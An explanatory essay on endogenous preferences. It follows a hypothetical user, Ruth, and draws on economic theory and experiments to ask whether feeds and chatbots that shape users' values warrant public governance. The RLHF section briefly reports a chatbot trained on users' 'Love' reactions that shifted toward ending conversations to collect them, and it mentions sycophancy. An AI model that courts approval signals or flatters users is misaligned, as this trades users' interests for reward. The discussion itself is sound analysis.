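# Endogenous Preferences and the Public Governance of AI-Shaped User Values

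## What preferences are and how technology can change them

An endogenous preference is one that an institution, product or policy has helped to produce or change. Economists have used the term mainly for preferences shaped by markets. The idea also applies to software that selects what people see or answers their questions, because companies tune such software on human reactions, often those of its own users. The dispute over whether law should address the resulting influence on wants and values draws on economics, philosophy and computer science.

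Suppose Ruth, a forty-year-old physiotherapist, installs a short-video app and subscribes to a chatbot in January. At that point she likes football highlights, thinks her city's new cycle lanes have slowed the ambulances, and regards thrift as part of a decent life. By December she would rather watch a stranger restore an old bicycle than watch football, and she no longer holds her opinion about the ambulances. She now finds thrift a bit joyless, and she tells the chatbot her worries before she tells her sister. Nobody has deceived her, and she enjoys both products. Is this a private matter between Ruth and two companies, or one that the public may govern?

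### Preference, belief and value

A preference is a ranking of options by how much a person wants them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), it is an evaluation rather than a claim of fact, it belongs to somebody, and it always compares one thing with another. Logicians write X ≻ Y for "X is preferred to Y" and usually assume that the relation is transitive, which means that anyone who ranks X above Y and Y above Z also ranks X above Z. A belief, which is what a person takes to be true, is mistaken if it doesn't match the world, but a preference is not mistaken just because it is unsatisfied.

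A value is a lasting commitment about what matters, by which people can judge their own preferences. Some writers use "preference" for all of these attitudes except belief. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) formally models preferences as something that an AI system's actions can change over time. It distinguishes four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. Keeping "value" for the lasting commitments makes it easier to say what has happened to Ruth.

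Her taste in videos changed without any change in her beliefs about football or bicycles. She now ranks the two in the opposite order, though none of her commitments favours either. With the cycle lanes, only a belief changed. She asked the chatbot about ambulance times, and its answer persuaded her that the lanes had made no difference to them. She would still rather have the parking spaces back, and she cares about emergency care as much as before.

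Thrift is the reverse case. Ruth's beliefs about prices haven't changed, and she still prefers a campsite to a hotel because she likes tents. But she no longer thinks people ought to live modestly, so when she notices that she wants an expensive phone, she has no standard left for criticizing that desire.

Beliefs, values and preferences often change together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and may abandon the preference once she stops believing this. A preference can also change while a value stays the same, which leaves people with wants they would rather not have. A smoker's preference not to want cigarettes is an example of what philosophers call a second-order preference. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that ranked feeds frustrate second-order preferences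 because the feeds rely on behaviour that reveals little about them. Brown adds that the feeds can also help users understand themselves better by prompting them to question who they are.

### Why economists usually take preferences as given

Economists call a preference exogenous when they treat it as fixed independently of the arrangement under study, and endogenous when they treat it as something the arrangement can change. The same preference can be either, depending on the question. An analyst who wants to know how Ruth would respond to a higher subscription price can take her liking for bicycle videos as given. That assumption is not safe when the question is whether the feed serves her well, because a year of using the feed may be part of the reason she likes them.

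According to *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998), the practice of taking wants as given is as old as liberal political philosophy. It lets economists leave the origin of wants to psychologists, and it guards against explaining any behaviour after the fact by saying that tastes changed. In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable preferences, combined with changes in prices and incomes, could explain even addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. Economists largely stopped discussing preference change after that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its entry also gives reasons to doubt that the method covers every case, including that people remember wanting different things and that the idea of refining one's taste makes little sense if tastes never change.

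Fixed preferences also let an economist judge a policy by whether people end up with options they rank higher. But suppose a feed leads Ruth to rank bicycles above football and then shows her more bicycles. This is an improvement by her December ranking but a loss by her January ranking, and the two rankings alone don't determine which one the economist should use.

Economists rarely observe directly how a person ranks options, so they infer the ranking from what the person chooses, clicks or buys. A preference inferred this way is called a revealed preference. On the simplest rule, if someone picks X when Y is also available, the observer concludes that this person ranks X at least as high as Y. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but inferring preferences from choices is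 still standard.

The inference needs choices to be consistent from one menu to the next, and sensible people sometimes break that condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a guest who stays at a friend's house for tea rather than go home. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the guest leaves. The guest likes tea as much as before, but has learned something about the host from the longer menu. In Ruth's case the app composes the menu, so her click at eleven at night shows which item she chose from those on the screen, but little about how she would rank whole evenings. Young adults who took part in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) blamed the gap between what they say they want and what their behaviour suggests on a mismatch between platforms' incentives and users' values. They found alternatives built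 on stated preferences more satisfying. These are self-reports, and people can be wrong about themselves in surveys as well as in feeds.

The political counterpart of revealed preference is consumer sovereignty, the principle that consumers' own choices should decide what firms produce. Historians usually trace the term to William Harold Hutt's book *Economists and the Public* (1936). Persky (1993) points out in *Retrospectives* that Hutt was mainly concerned with who should hold power in a free society and paid only passing attention to welfare or efficiency. The encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty* distinguishes the descriptive claim that consumers' wants ultimately steer the economy from the normative claim that they should. If producers help to form those wants, both claims need to be re-examined. A defender of the principle can reply that sellers, neighbours and parents have always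 influenced people's wants, and that people can still refuse to buy.

### What feeds and chatbots optimise

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks the items each user sees. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, give the Facebook News Feed and the YouTube homepage as examples. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides the work into four stages:

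1. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules.
2. Candidate generation makes a quick, rough selection from what remains, which on a large platform can be billions of items.
3. Ranking gives each candidate a score for this user at this moment.
4. Re-ranking adjusts the order for other aims, for instance to avoid a run of near-identical posts.

Most of the influence over what Ruth sees lies in the score. In the documentation for its "For You" feed, the social network X (2026) describes a model that takes a user's past activity and predicts the probability of fifteen actions for each post, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

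score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Actions such as liking have positive weights, and actions such as blocking have negative ones. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a block, a pleasant post with probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.1% scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A contentious post with probabilities of 4%, 3% and 0.2% scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24. The contentious post goes first because the chosen weights count a reply ten times as much as a like, even though the user is less likely to like the post and twice as likely to block its author.

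Engagement is the measured use of a service, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Companies have a commercial reason to rank content by engagement, which is that it helps them retain users. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that platforms care about engagement for this reason, and that in experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds stay with the service at substantially higher rates than users with unranked feeds. None of the fifteen actions on X's list shows whether a user will later be glad of the time spent.

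Chatbots came to their present form by a different route. Developers start from a language model that has learned to predict text and adjust it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce responses that people are likely to rate highly. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out two components. In the first, raters compare pairs of answers to the same question, and engineers use the verdicts to fit a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score r. The usual formula ties the scores to the verdicts:

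P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to pick either. If answer A scores one point higher, a rater picks it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. In the second component, engineers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The rater's verdict is an approval signal, meaning a judgement by a user or rater that a response was good. In ordinary RLHF, trained annotators make these judgements by following written guidelines, and Ruth has no part in them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider this reliance on annotators a weakness, because annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities. They trained a model partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of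 Meta's chatbot attach to about one message in a thousand. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes a ChatGPT update that similarly added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts as a reward. Ruth's own reactions can therefore become training data for the product she talks to.

Users' approval of a service can differ from their engagement with it. People return nightly to services they think poorly of, and they give high marks to an answer that lets them close the app. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, the version trained hardest on Love reactions received 28% more of them in a live test. Users often give these reactions at the end of a conversation, and the model's behaviour shifted to match. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. A reward for longer conversations would have discouraged both changes.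 Across users, though, approval and engagement were positively correlated. Users whose share of Love reactions was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, but this does not show that pleasing answers caused them to return.

Developers can also use RLHF to optimize directly for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked competing replies by how engaging they were, and those rankings supplied the main reward. The team also predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used the predictions to select training examples. In week-long tests, the largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged. What a chatbot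 becomes good at thus depends heavily on what developers ask raters to judge. The tests measured use, so they don't show whether anyone's preferences changed.

### What counts as public governance

Public governance means binding or authoritative decisions by public bodies, including laws, regulations, court rulings and formal public deliberation. Bans are one form. A disclosure rule could require the video company to tell Ruth which of her actions raise an item's score. A design rule could require the app to ship with autoplay off. Under liability law, a court could order a company to compensate someone harmed by a careless design. A parliament could also convene a panel of citizens to hear evidence on companion chatbots, and commit to responding to its recommendations.

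Ruth's decision to delete the app, her sister's advice, and a company's unprompted change to its own reward model all fall outside the term, although any of these might affect her more than a statute would. The public measures also differ in how far they intervene in her preferences. Disclosure leaves the feed as it was, while a ban takes an option away. Someone who thinks the state should not judge people's tastes may consistently reject the ban and accept the disclosure rule.

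### Three questions to keep apart

Ruth's preferences in December are weak evidence that the technology changed her values, because people change in a year anyway. To establish the cause, a researcher would need to compare her with similar people who had a different feed or none. The researcher would also need to distinguish a changed preference from changed behaviour. Bowles suggests testing whether the preference still explains what people do outside the setting where they acquired it. By this test, the feed changed only Ruth's viewing if she forgets about bicycles as soon as the app stops showing them, but she has acquired a real preference if she then signs up for a repair class.

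No experiment can settle whether the change is bad without a standard of what is good for Ruth, or of what counts as a fair way to influence her. Her interest in bicycles might enrich her life even if the feed caused all of it. Losing her thrift could free her or leave her worse off. Schools and anti-smoking campaigns shape what people want on purpose, as Kanwal and Tran note, and many people approve of them, so an outside cause does not by itself count against a preference.

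Whether the public may act on a change in someone's preferences depends on the harm, but also on who would have the authority to decide, by what procedure, and how much the action would restrict free speech and choice. If a friend talked Ruth into a foolish opinion, few people would want a regulator to step in. Yet a legislature with no view on bicycles or thrift might require the video company to disclose how it ranks items, on the ground that users are entitled to know how a company selects what they see.

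## The argument that markets shape what people want

Economists were arguing about whether sellers create the wants they serve long before social media feeds and chatbots existed. John Kenneth Galbraith made the best-known case that they do, and Friedrich Hayek, a defender of free markets, wrote the best-known reply. Later economists asked whether markets also change people when nobody is trying to persuade them.

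### Galbraith's dependence effect

In *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) asked why rich countries still treated rising output as urgent. Standard theory seemed to imply that more output should matter less as people grew richer, because marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from one more unit of a good, falls as a person acquires more of it. Another loaf of bread matters far more to a hungry household than to a well-fed one. Galbraith argued that economists avoided this conclusion by refusing to compare a person's satisfactions at different dates. Without such comparisons, nobody could prove that a new car meant less to a man than a dry roof had meant to him twenty years earlier.

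Galbraith's objection did not depend on such comparisons. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The case for producing more consumer goods rests on the urgency of the wants that the goods satisfy.
2. Wants support that case only if they arise independently of the production that satisfies them.
3. In a rich society, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies.
4. The urgency of those wants therefore cannot show that the production is important.

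Galbraith defended the second premise with a story about demons that fill a man every morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. If the demons arrive on their own, it makes sense for him to find the shirts. But if he bred the demons himself, and each new shirt excites them further, he might do better to get rid of the demons. According to Econlib's encyclopedia entry on Galbraith, he thought a society could reasonably satisfy even frivolous wants, provided that production had not created them.

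For the third premise he described two routes, which he together called the dependence effect. People come to want what they see their neighbours own (the passive route), and firms create wants by advertising (the active route). He cited the amount spent on advertising, which a later edition puts at about $110 billion in 1987, but allowed that not all of this spending creates wants. The figure is weaker evidence than he supposed. It shows that firms expect advertising to pay, but advertising can pay by persuading buyers to switch soaps without making anyone want more soap.

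The more cautious of Galbraith's two conclusions is that people may be no better off when production is higher. Suppose a household has 100 wants and can satisfy 80 of them. Ten years later it can satisfy 120, but emulation and advertising have raised its wants to 150. It satisfies 80% of its wants in both years, so it is no better off if its welfare depends on that proportion. An economist who counted satisfied wants would instead report a 50% improvement.

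Galbraith concluded that if nobody would want a good unless firms created the demand for it, its utility without that effort is zero. He regarded such goods as the marginal part of output, and inferred that the marginal utility of total output, without advertising and salesmanship, was also zero.

### Hayek's reply and what survives it

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed that production helps to create wants but denied that this makes them unimportant. He thought innate wants were probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. His own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him, and nobody felt a need for literature before there was any. Schools try to instil a taste for it and employ writers to help. Galbraith's reasoning would imply that literature, music and painting have little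 value because production creates the want for them, a conclusion he would not have accepted.

Hayek treated emulation in the same way. He recalled Europeans who went short of food to dress respectably. They may have been foolish, but it doesn't follow that they had more income than they could use well, or that the needs they neglected were unimportant.

Hayek also objected to Galbraith's description of wants as the "fruits" of production, because it implies, without quite stating, that producers determine what people want. He argued that producers all compete to sway consumers, and that the example of other consumers has more influence than any one firm. In his view, producers' uncoordinated efforts are one part of the environment that shapes people's tastes, and each consumer still chooses among the competing offers. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if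 a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, but he thought no producer could.

The example of literature refutes the bold conclusion. The inference to zero utility is also mistaken. If nobody would want a product without the advertising, it would have no value in a world without the advertising. But actual buyers have seen the advertising and may get a great deal from the product.

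The argument still supports a narrower claim, that sales and satisfaction, which are usually a sign that a product was worth producing, are a weaker sign if the seller also created the want. They could look much the same whether the product improved buyers' lives or only relieved a craving that the seller had induced. This does not imply that such products are worthless, so Austen's novels are no counterexample. Her readers can defend them on grounds other than sales, such as what they notice about people after reading her. The maker of a heavily advertised mouthwash would also need other grounds, and which grounds should count is a question about welfare. The same reasoning applies to public bodies. A ministry that teaches schoolchildren to love museums cannot justify building more of them by pointing to long queues.

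### Five channels from economic institutions to preferences

Galbraith and Hayek were thinking mainly of goods on display, which people see and come to want. Bowles set emulation aside and said little about advertising, to ask what people learn from how an economy organises their dealings with each other. Markets, bureaucracies and family customs are all rules for deciding who gets what, but they also determine who meets whom, on what terms and for which tasks. In an idealised market, these contacts are brief and impersonal. Bowles uses "preference" for any lasting reason for behaviour, so some of his examples concern values rather than rankings of options. He identifies five channels through which economic institutions shape preferences.

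How a situation is framed affects which actions seem appropriate. In Rwanda, custom obliged people to share inherited land with relatives who had too little, but not land they had bought. Among the Tiv of Nigeria, people sorted goods into separate spheres and disapproved of exchanges between them. They paid brass rods, which were prestige goods, for household goods only when in desperate need. General-purpose money gave everything a price on one scale, and the range of permissible exchanges widened. Such cases may show new behaviour without new preferences, because a market setting can bring out self-interest that people already had. Bowles would count them as real changes of preference if people kept behaving in the new way outside the market, but he knew of no evidence that they do.

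Rewards can alter how much people want to do something for its own sake. In 1974 William Upton reported a field experiment with 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver, some of whom were offered money. Among people who had shown strong motivation by donating before, those offered money were substantially less likely to give blood than those who were not. Among the less motivated, the offer had a positive effect that could have been due to chance. A likely reason is that people value the sense of acting on their own initiative, and payment weakens it. Close supervision and imposed deadlines seem to have similar effects, so the problem is not limited to money or markets. Payment does not always have this effect. Sethi, in *Sam Bowles on Endogenous Preferences*, notes that modest payments raised Covid vaccination rates in Sweden, while an American trial found negative effects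 among hesitant people.

Norms such as honesty spread more easily where people gain from a reputation for them. In Thailand, wholesale rice buyers can check quality on the spot and trade impersonally, while buyers of raw rubber, who cannot check it this way, deal with sellers they trust. Honesty therefore benefits rubber sellers more than rice sellers. Bowles infers that markets like the one for rice give trustworthiness and generosity less chance to spread, because strangers who will not meet again can neither punish a cheat nor return a favour. He adds that norms of cooperation are not always good for the public, since they can also help firms to collude.

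The tasks people do at work influence what they value elsewhere. For three decades the sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues studied how much freedom employees had to direct their own work. In samples of men from the United States, Japan and Poland, those with more freedom also valued self-direction more in their leisure and in raising their children. Independent-minded people might choose independent jobs, so the researchers also followed workers over time. They found effects in both directions, and the effect of the job on the person was robust. Robert Karasek studied job changes that did not originate with the workers, during a period of job redesign in Sweden between 1968 and 1974. People whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics. The result was significant in eight of the nine groups he examined.

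Cultural transmission, the process by which people acquire values from parents, teachers and peers, also depends on the economy. Trade over long distances requires strangers to communicate precisely, and the anthropologist Ernest Gellner argued that this need moved the upbringing of children from kin and village to specialised schools. Two linked American studies in the early 1970s found that supervisors and teachers both gave better ratings to people whose peers called them dependable and punctual, and worse ratings to people whose peers called them creative or independent. Bowles admits that it was not known whether schools produce the traits they reward.

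He also gives a simple model of how a trait can persist although it pays badly. Let p be the share of people with trait x, such as keeping promises to strangers, while everyone else has trait y. People copy traits partly because they pay, with average payoffs bₓ and b_y, and partly because they are common. The weight on conformity is α, its strength is σ, and k is the share at which conformity favours neither trait. The shares hold steady when

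ασ(p − k) / (1 − α) = b_y − bₓ

With α = 0.5, σ = 1, k = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the left side is 0.3. Promise-breakers then do better by 0.3, but their trait does not spread because people's tendency to copy the majority offsets the gain. An economic institution can upset this balance by changing the payoffs, who meets whom, or whom the young imitate. A study of herding and farming peoples fits the idea that conformity matters. Farmers in mainly herding tribes valued independence almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes, even though both groups farmed for a living.

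Bowles wrote that few of the five effects had enough evidence to convince a confirmed sceptic, though he found most of them plausible. The studies of work are the most persuasive because they follow the same people over time. These effects also give less reason to take comfort in competition, as Hayek did. Rival sellers may cancel out one another's persuasion, but competition does not offset the effects of impersonal trade or obedience at work, which can arise without any seller intending them.

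### The rival account: stable tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, went further than taking tastes as given and proposed that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. When behaviour changes, they argued, economists should therefore look for a change in prices, incomes or skills. They accepted that nobody could prove the hypothesis directly, and asked readers to judge it by how useful its predictions were.

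The proposal assumes that people ultimately want things they produce for themselves from goods, time and skill, such as nourishment, prestige or the enjoyment of music, rather than the goods themselves. Each of these things has a shadow price, meaning the money and time a person needs to produce one more unit of it. The shadow price can change while the person's taste stays the same.

This scheme can explain habit and custom fairly easily. Someone who always uses the same shop saves the effort of comparing prices. Older people adapt less to a new environment because their skills suit the old one and they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new skills. This explanation does not require their tastes to be more rigid.

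Stigler and Becker answered Galbraith directly, arguing that advertising supplies knowledge, "real or fancied", about what a product will do. Suppose a brooch costs £100 and a buyer expects two units of prestige from it, so that prestige costs £50 a unit. If an advertisement persuades her that the brooch will bring four units, the price of prestige falls to £25 a unit and she becomes more likely to buy. She wants prestige no more than before, but her belief about the brooch has changed, perhaps to a false one. The theory works well for advertisements that inform or mislead. It is less useful for campaigns that teach people to care about prestige in the first place, because it assumes that this doesn't happen.

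### A taste for string quartets, explained twice

Suppose Ruth, the physiotherapist with the bicycle videos, starts going to string quartet concerts because a colleague has a spare ticket. She is bored for months, but two years later she goes every week and buys her own tickets.

Stigler and Becker would say that she has built up "consumption capital". Her appreciation of music depends on the time she gives it and on her skill as a listener, and the skill grows with past listening. They write the shadow price of appreciation as

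π = w / MP − A

where w is the value of an hour of her time, MP is the appreciation that one more hour yields, and A is the value of the time that today's practice will save her later. Leave A aside and let an hour be worth £20. At first an hour yields two units of appreciation, at £10 each. After two years it yields five, at £4 each. Ruth consumes more because the price has fallen, much as she buys more strawberries in June.

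She does not necessarily spend more time at concerts. If she began with four units, she needed two hours to produce them. If the lower price leads her to want eight units, she now needs only 1.6 hours, but if she wants twenty, she needs four. Her attendance therefore rises only if her demand is responsive enough to price. In the paper's account of heroin, the process runs in reverse. Past use makes each unit of euphoria more costly to produce, so if demand responds little to price, the addict takes more of the drug while getting less euphoria from it.

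On the endogenous account, Ruth's ranking itself has changed. Repeated exposure can make people like things, and she may also have picked up the taste from a colleague she admires. The two accounts differ on what would have happened if Ruth had had a trained ear on the first evening. Stigler and Becker's theory implies that she would have enjoyed the concert as much as she does now. If her ranking has changed since then, she might have followed every modulation and still preferred to watch football.

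Concertgoers may come to like concerts because their tastes change or because they become better listeners, and observing that they like concerts more does not show which. An article in Mises Daily complains that Stigler and Becker defined changes of taste out of existence by calling them changes in consumption capital. The complaint is fair when the only evidence of the capital is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Researchers could avoid this circularity by measuring listening skill separately, for instance by testing whether people recognise a returning theme. If exposure increased liking among people whose skill had not improved, that would count against the stable-taste account. The account would gain support if ear training on unfamiliar music increased liking for quartets the listeners had never heard.

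Existing surveys of listeners don't make such fine distinctions. *Demand*, a handbook chapter on the arts, reports an Italian survey in which people who made music themselves had broad tastes as listeners, while everyone else listened mainly to popular music. Playing may build skill or change taste, or people with broad tastes may be more likely to take up an instrument. The chapter also mentions theories of "learning by consuming", which suggest that Ruth may instead have liked quartets all along and needed experience to find out.

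Changes that spread beyond the original activity are harder to explain with stable tastes. Bowles cites an experiment by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke in which less than four hours of assigned tasks changed people's attitudes on subjects that did not come up in the tasks, including family life and the individual's relation to society. Getting better at a task does not obviously explain why someone would think differently about families. Stigler and Becker left attitudes to risk out of their survey. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* (2002) models these attitudes as a product of people's exposure to market and other risks, and presents evidence that risk aversion responds to market arrangements.

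The stable-taste account works best for enjoyments that take practice, where it may well predict what people do as accurately as its rival. It explains commitments less well. Ruth's loss of respect for thrift, for example, did not reduce the time or money she needed to produce anything.

### Influence, determination and deliberate creation

Writers on this subject often shift between claiming that markets influence preferences, that markets determine them, and that sellers deliberately create them, though each claim needs different evidence.

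Economic arrangements influence what people want as long as some people would want different things under different arrangements. Hayek readily accepted this, and the Swedish workers are a reasonable example. Stigler and Becker would describe the workers in terms of skills and costs, but they would not need to deny that the workers' behaviour changed.

To establish that markets determine what people want, a researcher would have to show that family, friends and temperament explain little of it. None of the evidence comes close to showing this. People who live in the same economy and see the same advertisements still want different things.

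To create a want deliberately, a firm must intend to create it and succeed. When Galbraith's book appeared, textbook writers answered him with the Edsel, a car that Ford ambitiously designed and promoted but the public declined to buy. The Edsel's failure refutes the claim that producers determine demand, but a firm that fails to create a want for one car may succeed with another. Commercial success is also weak evidence that a firm created a want, since a popular product may meet one that people already had. Bowles cites research from the 1950s which found that personal contact did considerably more than advertising to make people switch brands of food and soap.

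Evidence about one claim therefore often has no bearing on another. A critic who shows that work under orders makes people passive has not shown that any employer intended this effect. The failure of many advertising campaigns does not show that markets do not shape preferences.

Hayek's case against the claim that producers determine consumers' wants also depended on the conditions of his time. He assumed that many sellers competed and that none controlled the example set by other consumers. An advertiser in 1961 bought a magazine page that every reader saw, and learned little about which readers it had swayed. Ruth's video app selects which products and which other people's enthusiasms she sees, and adjusts the selection to her reactions. She can still delete the app, and she still has a sister and colleagues outside it. How far the app could shape her wants is an empirical question that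 cannot be settled by Hayek's reasoning about rival producers.

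## What experiments show about markets and moral values

Most experiments on how markets change people concern moral conduct rather than tastes. Researchers have measured whether prices, fines and trade make people less considerate, honest or generous, or more willing to harm a third party for money. Bowles's test of whether a change carries over outside the setting that produced it also matters here, because someone who behaves worse in a market may have the same standards as before but fail to meet them, or may have learned something new about the situation.

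### Fines, payments and moral motives

An incentive crowds out a moral motive when it weakens people's readiness to do something because it is right or kind. It crowds the motive in when it strengthens that readiness. The best-known example of crowding out comes from day-care centres in Haifa. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted how often parents collected their children late at ten private centres over twenty weeks. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3 at the time, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They cancelled it at the start of the seventeenth week. The other four centres changed nothing. The average number of late arrivals per centre per week was:

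| | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four comparison centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini give two main explanations and admit that they cannot tell from their data which is right. One is that the fine changed what parents believed about the penalty for lateness. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents who were often late risked some unknown penalty, perhaps even the loss of their child's place. Once the centre announced the fine, they could infer that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen, and they still knew this after the fine ended. The other explanation is that a social norm had held parents back. They saw a teacher's waiting after hours as a favour that they should not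 abuse. Once the waiting had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked.

Only the explanation based on norms involves moral motives, and it does not require a change of values. Parents could still believe that exploiting a favour is wrong but no longer see the teacher's time as a favour. The study therefore shows that the change in behaviour lasted at least four weeks after its cause ended, but not that anyone's values changed.

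*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up with ten centres, found the same result and recorded the delays of individual families. Lateness increased most among families who had often been late before the fine. This counts slightly against the idea that the fine destroyed a strong sense of duty, since these families presumably had less of it to lose, although they may also have had the most use for extra time.

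Outside Israel the effect has been less consistent. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a fine still a price?*, described the day-care situation to people recruited online and asked how late they would expect to be. People expected to be less late when there was a fine, and Metcalf and colleagues did not see the shift in moral attitudes that the norms explanation predicts. But people may not react to a real fine as they do to an imagined one. In a French city that began fining parents at its municipal day-care centres, lateness did not rise as it had in Haifa. The city had consulted parents, explained the trouble that delays caused staff, and set fines according to the length of the delay and the parents' income, with exclusion as a last resort. The explanations may have kept the moral motive alive, and the threat of exclusion meant parents knew they could face something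 worse than a small fine.

Bowles returned to the subject in later reviews. In 2012 he and Sandra Polanía-Reyes surveyed fifty experiments and found that crowding out was common and that crowding in also happened, though less often. The effect of an incentive has two parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through motives

Suppose a subsidy would raise donations by £10 per person if it didn't affect people's motives, but it also makes giving feel less generous, which lowers donations by £4. Donations still rise by £6 per person, even though the subsidy has crowded out part of the moral motive. An incentive backfires only if the loss from weakened motives is larger than the direct gain, so cases like Haifa are extreme.

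The effect of an incentive depends heavily on who imposes it and what people think it means. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, investors sent money to a partner and asked for some of it back. Some investors could threaten to fine a partner who returned too little. Partners returned least when the investor made the threat, and most when the investor could have made it but chose not to. A threat from someone who stands to gain by it suggests distrust or greed. By contrast, in games where members of a group contribute to a common fund, fines from fellow members often raise contributions, probably because the fines express disapproval and people feel ashamed.

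Bowles's best-known example of how incentives and morals may complement each other is Ireland's tax on plastic shopping bags. The government introduced the 15-cent charge in 2002, after a publicity campaign, and bag use fell by more than 90% within weeks. Carrying a plastic bag became mildly disgraceful. The price alone would have had some effect, so the fall doesn't measure how much the moral message contributed.

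Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also distinguish two ways incentives can affect motives. An incentive can act as a cue that brings out a motive a person already has, or it can change which motives people acquire as they learn from experience. A laboratory session of an hour or two can provide good evidence about cues but is too short to show people acquiring new values.

### Market exposure across societies

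Comparisons between societies cover far longer periods. Around 2000, Joseph Henrich and colleagues, including Bowles, had people in fifteen small-scale societies in twelve countries play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money with a second player, who can accept or reject the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. If everyone cared only about money, the second player would accept any positive amount and the first would offer as little as possible.

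No society behaved like this. Average offers ranged from about 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The researchers ranked the societies by how much people traded in markets and by how much their livelihood depended on cooperating with people outside the family. Average offers were higher in societies that ranked higher on either measure, and the two rankings together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation. This was evidence against the view that markets simply make people selfish, but it came from only fifteen data points, and the researchers had ranked the societies by their own judgement. Within a society, differences in people's economic circumstances did not reliably predict what they offered.

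Players often seem to have treated the games like familiar situations. The Orma of Kenya likened a game about contributing to a common fund to *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, where accepting a large gift creates an obligation, some players rejected offers of more than half the money. Each society's habits affected play, but the games cannot show whether people had different values or applied the rules of different everyday situations.

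Folk tales also provide evidence. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke (2023) used a catalogue of tales from 943 pre-industrial societies and measured the importance of markets in each society by how many of thirty concepts, such as trade, money and profit, appeared in its tales. He used similar word lists to measure trust and moral universalism, which emphasizes general principles such as fairness and tolerance over family, homeland and obedience. A society one standard deviation higher on the market measure scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on both trust and universalism.

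The link also held between neighbouring societies less than 100 kilometres apart. More education, a rough indicator of modernisation, was associated with less universalism, so modernisation in general is unlikely to explain the link. To examine cause and effect, Enke used differences in trade that came from old trade routes and the variety of local ecosystems, but called this evidence tentative. Word counts also ignore context, so a tale mocking a greedy merchant counts towards trade as much as one praising an honest merchant. Still, people hand down tales over generations, so tales reflect lasting commitments better than games played in one afternoon do.

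*Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco, 2023) compares people within the same villages in Greenland. Some live by hunting and fishing and share much of their catch, while others work in shops, offices or public services and buy most of their food. The design and figures given here come from an earlier version of the study in *Essays on the Political Economy of Development* (Agneman, 2020). In 13 towns and settlements, 543 people rolled a die in private and reported the result, earning 10 kroner for each point. The experimenters could not tell whether any individual cheated, but honest reports would average 35 kroner. They told one group nothing about who would lose if participants claimed more, told a second group that another participant would lose, and told a third that the loser would be someone from their own town or settlement. Average claims in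 the three groups were 39.0, 38.7 and 35.1 kroner, respectively.

Only people in the traditional economy showed this pattern. Those who worked in hunting, fishing or boating claimed 10.5 kroner less when a fellow villager, rather than a stranger, would bear the cost. Those who got at least half their food from hunting, fishing, gathering or sharing claimed 6.9 kroner less. Participants in the market economy did not inflate their claims, whether a fellow villager or a stranger would bear the cost.

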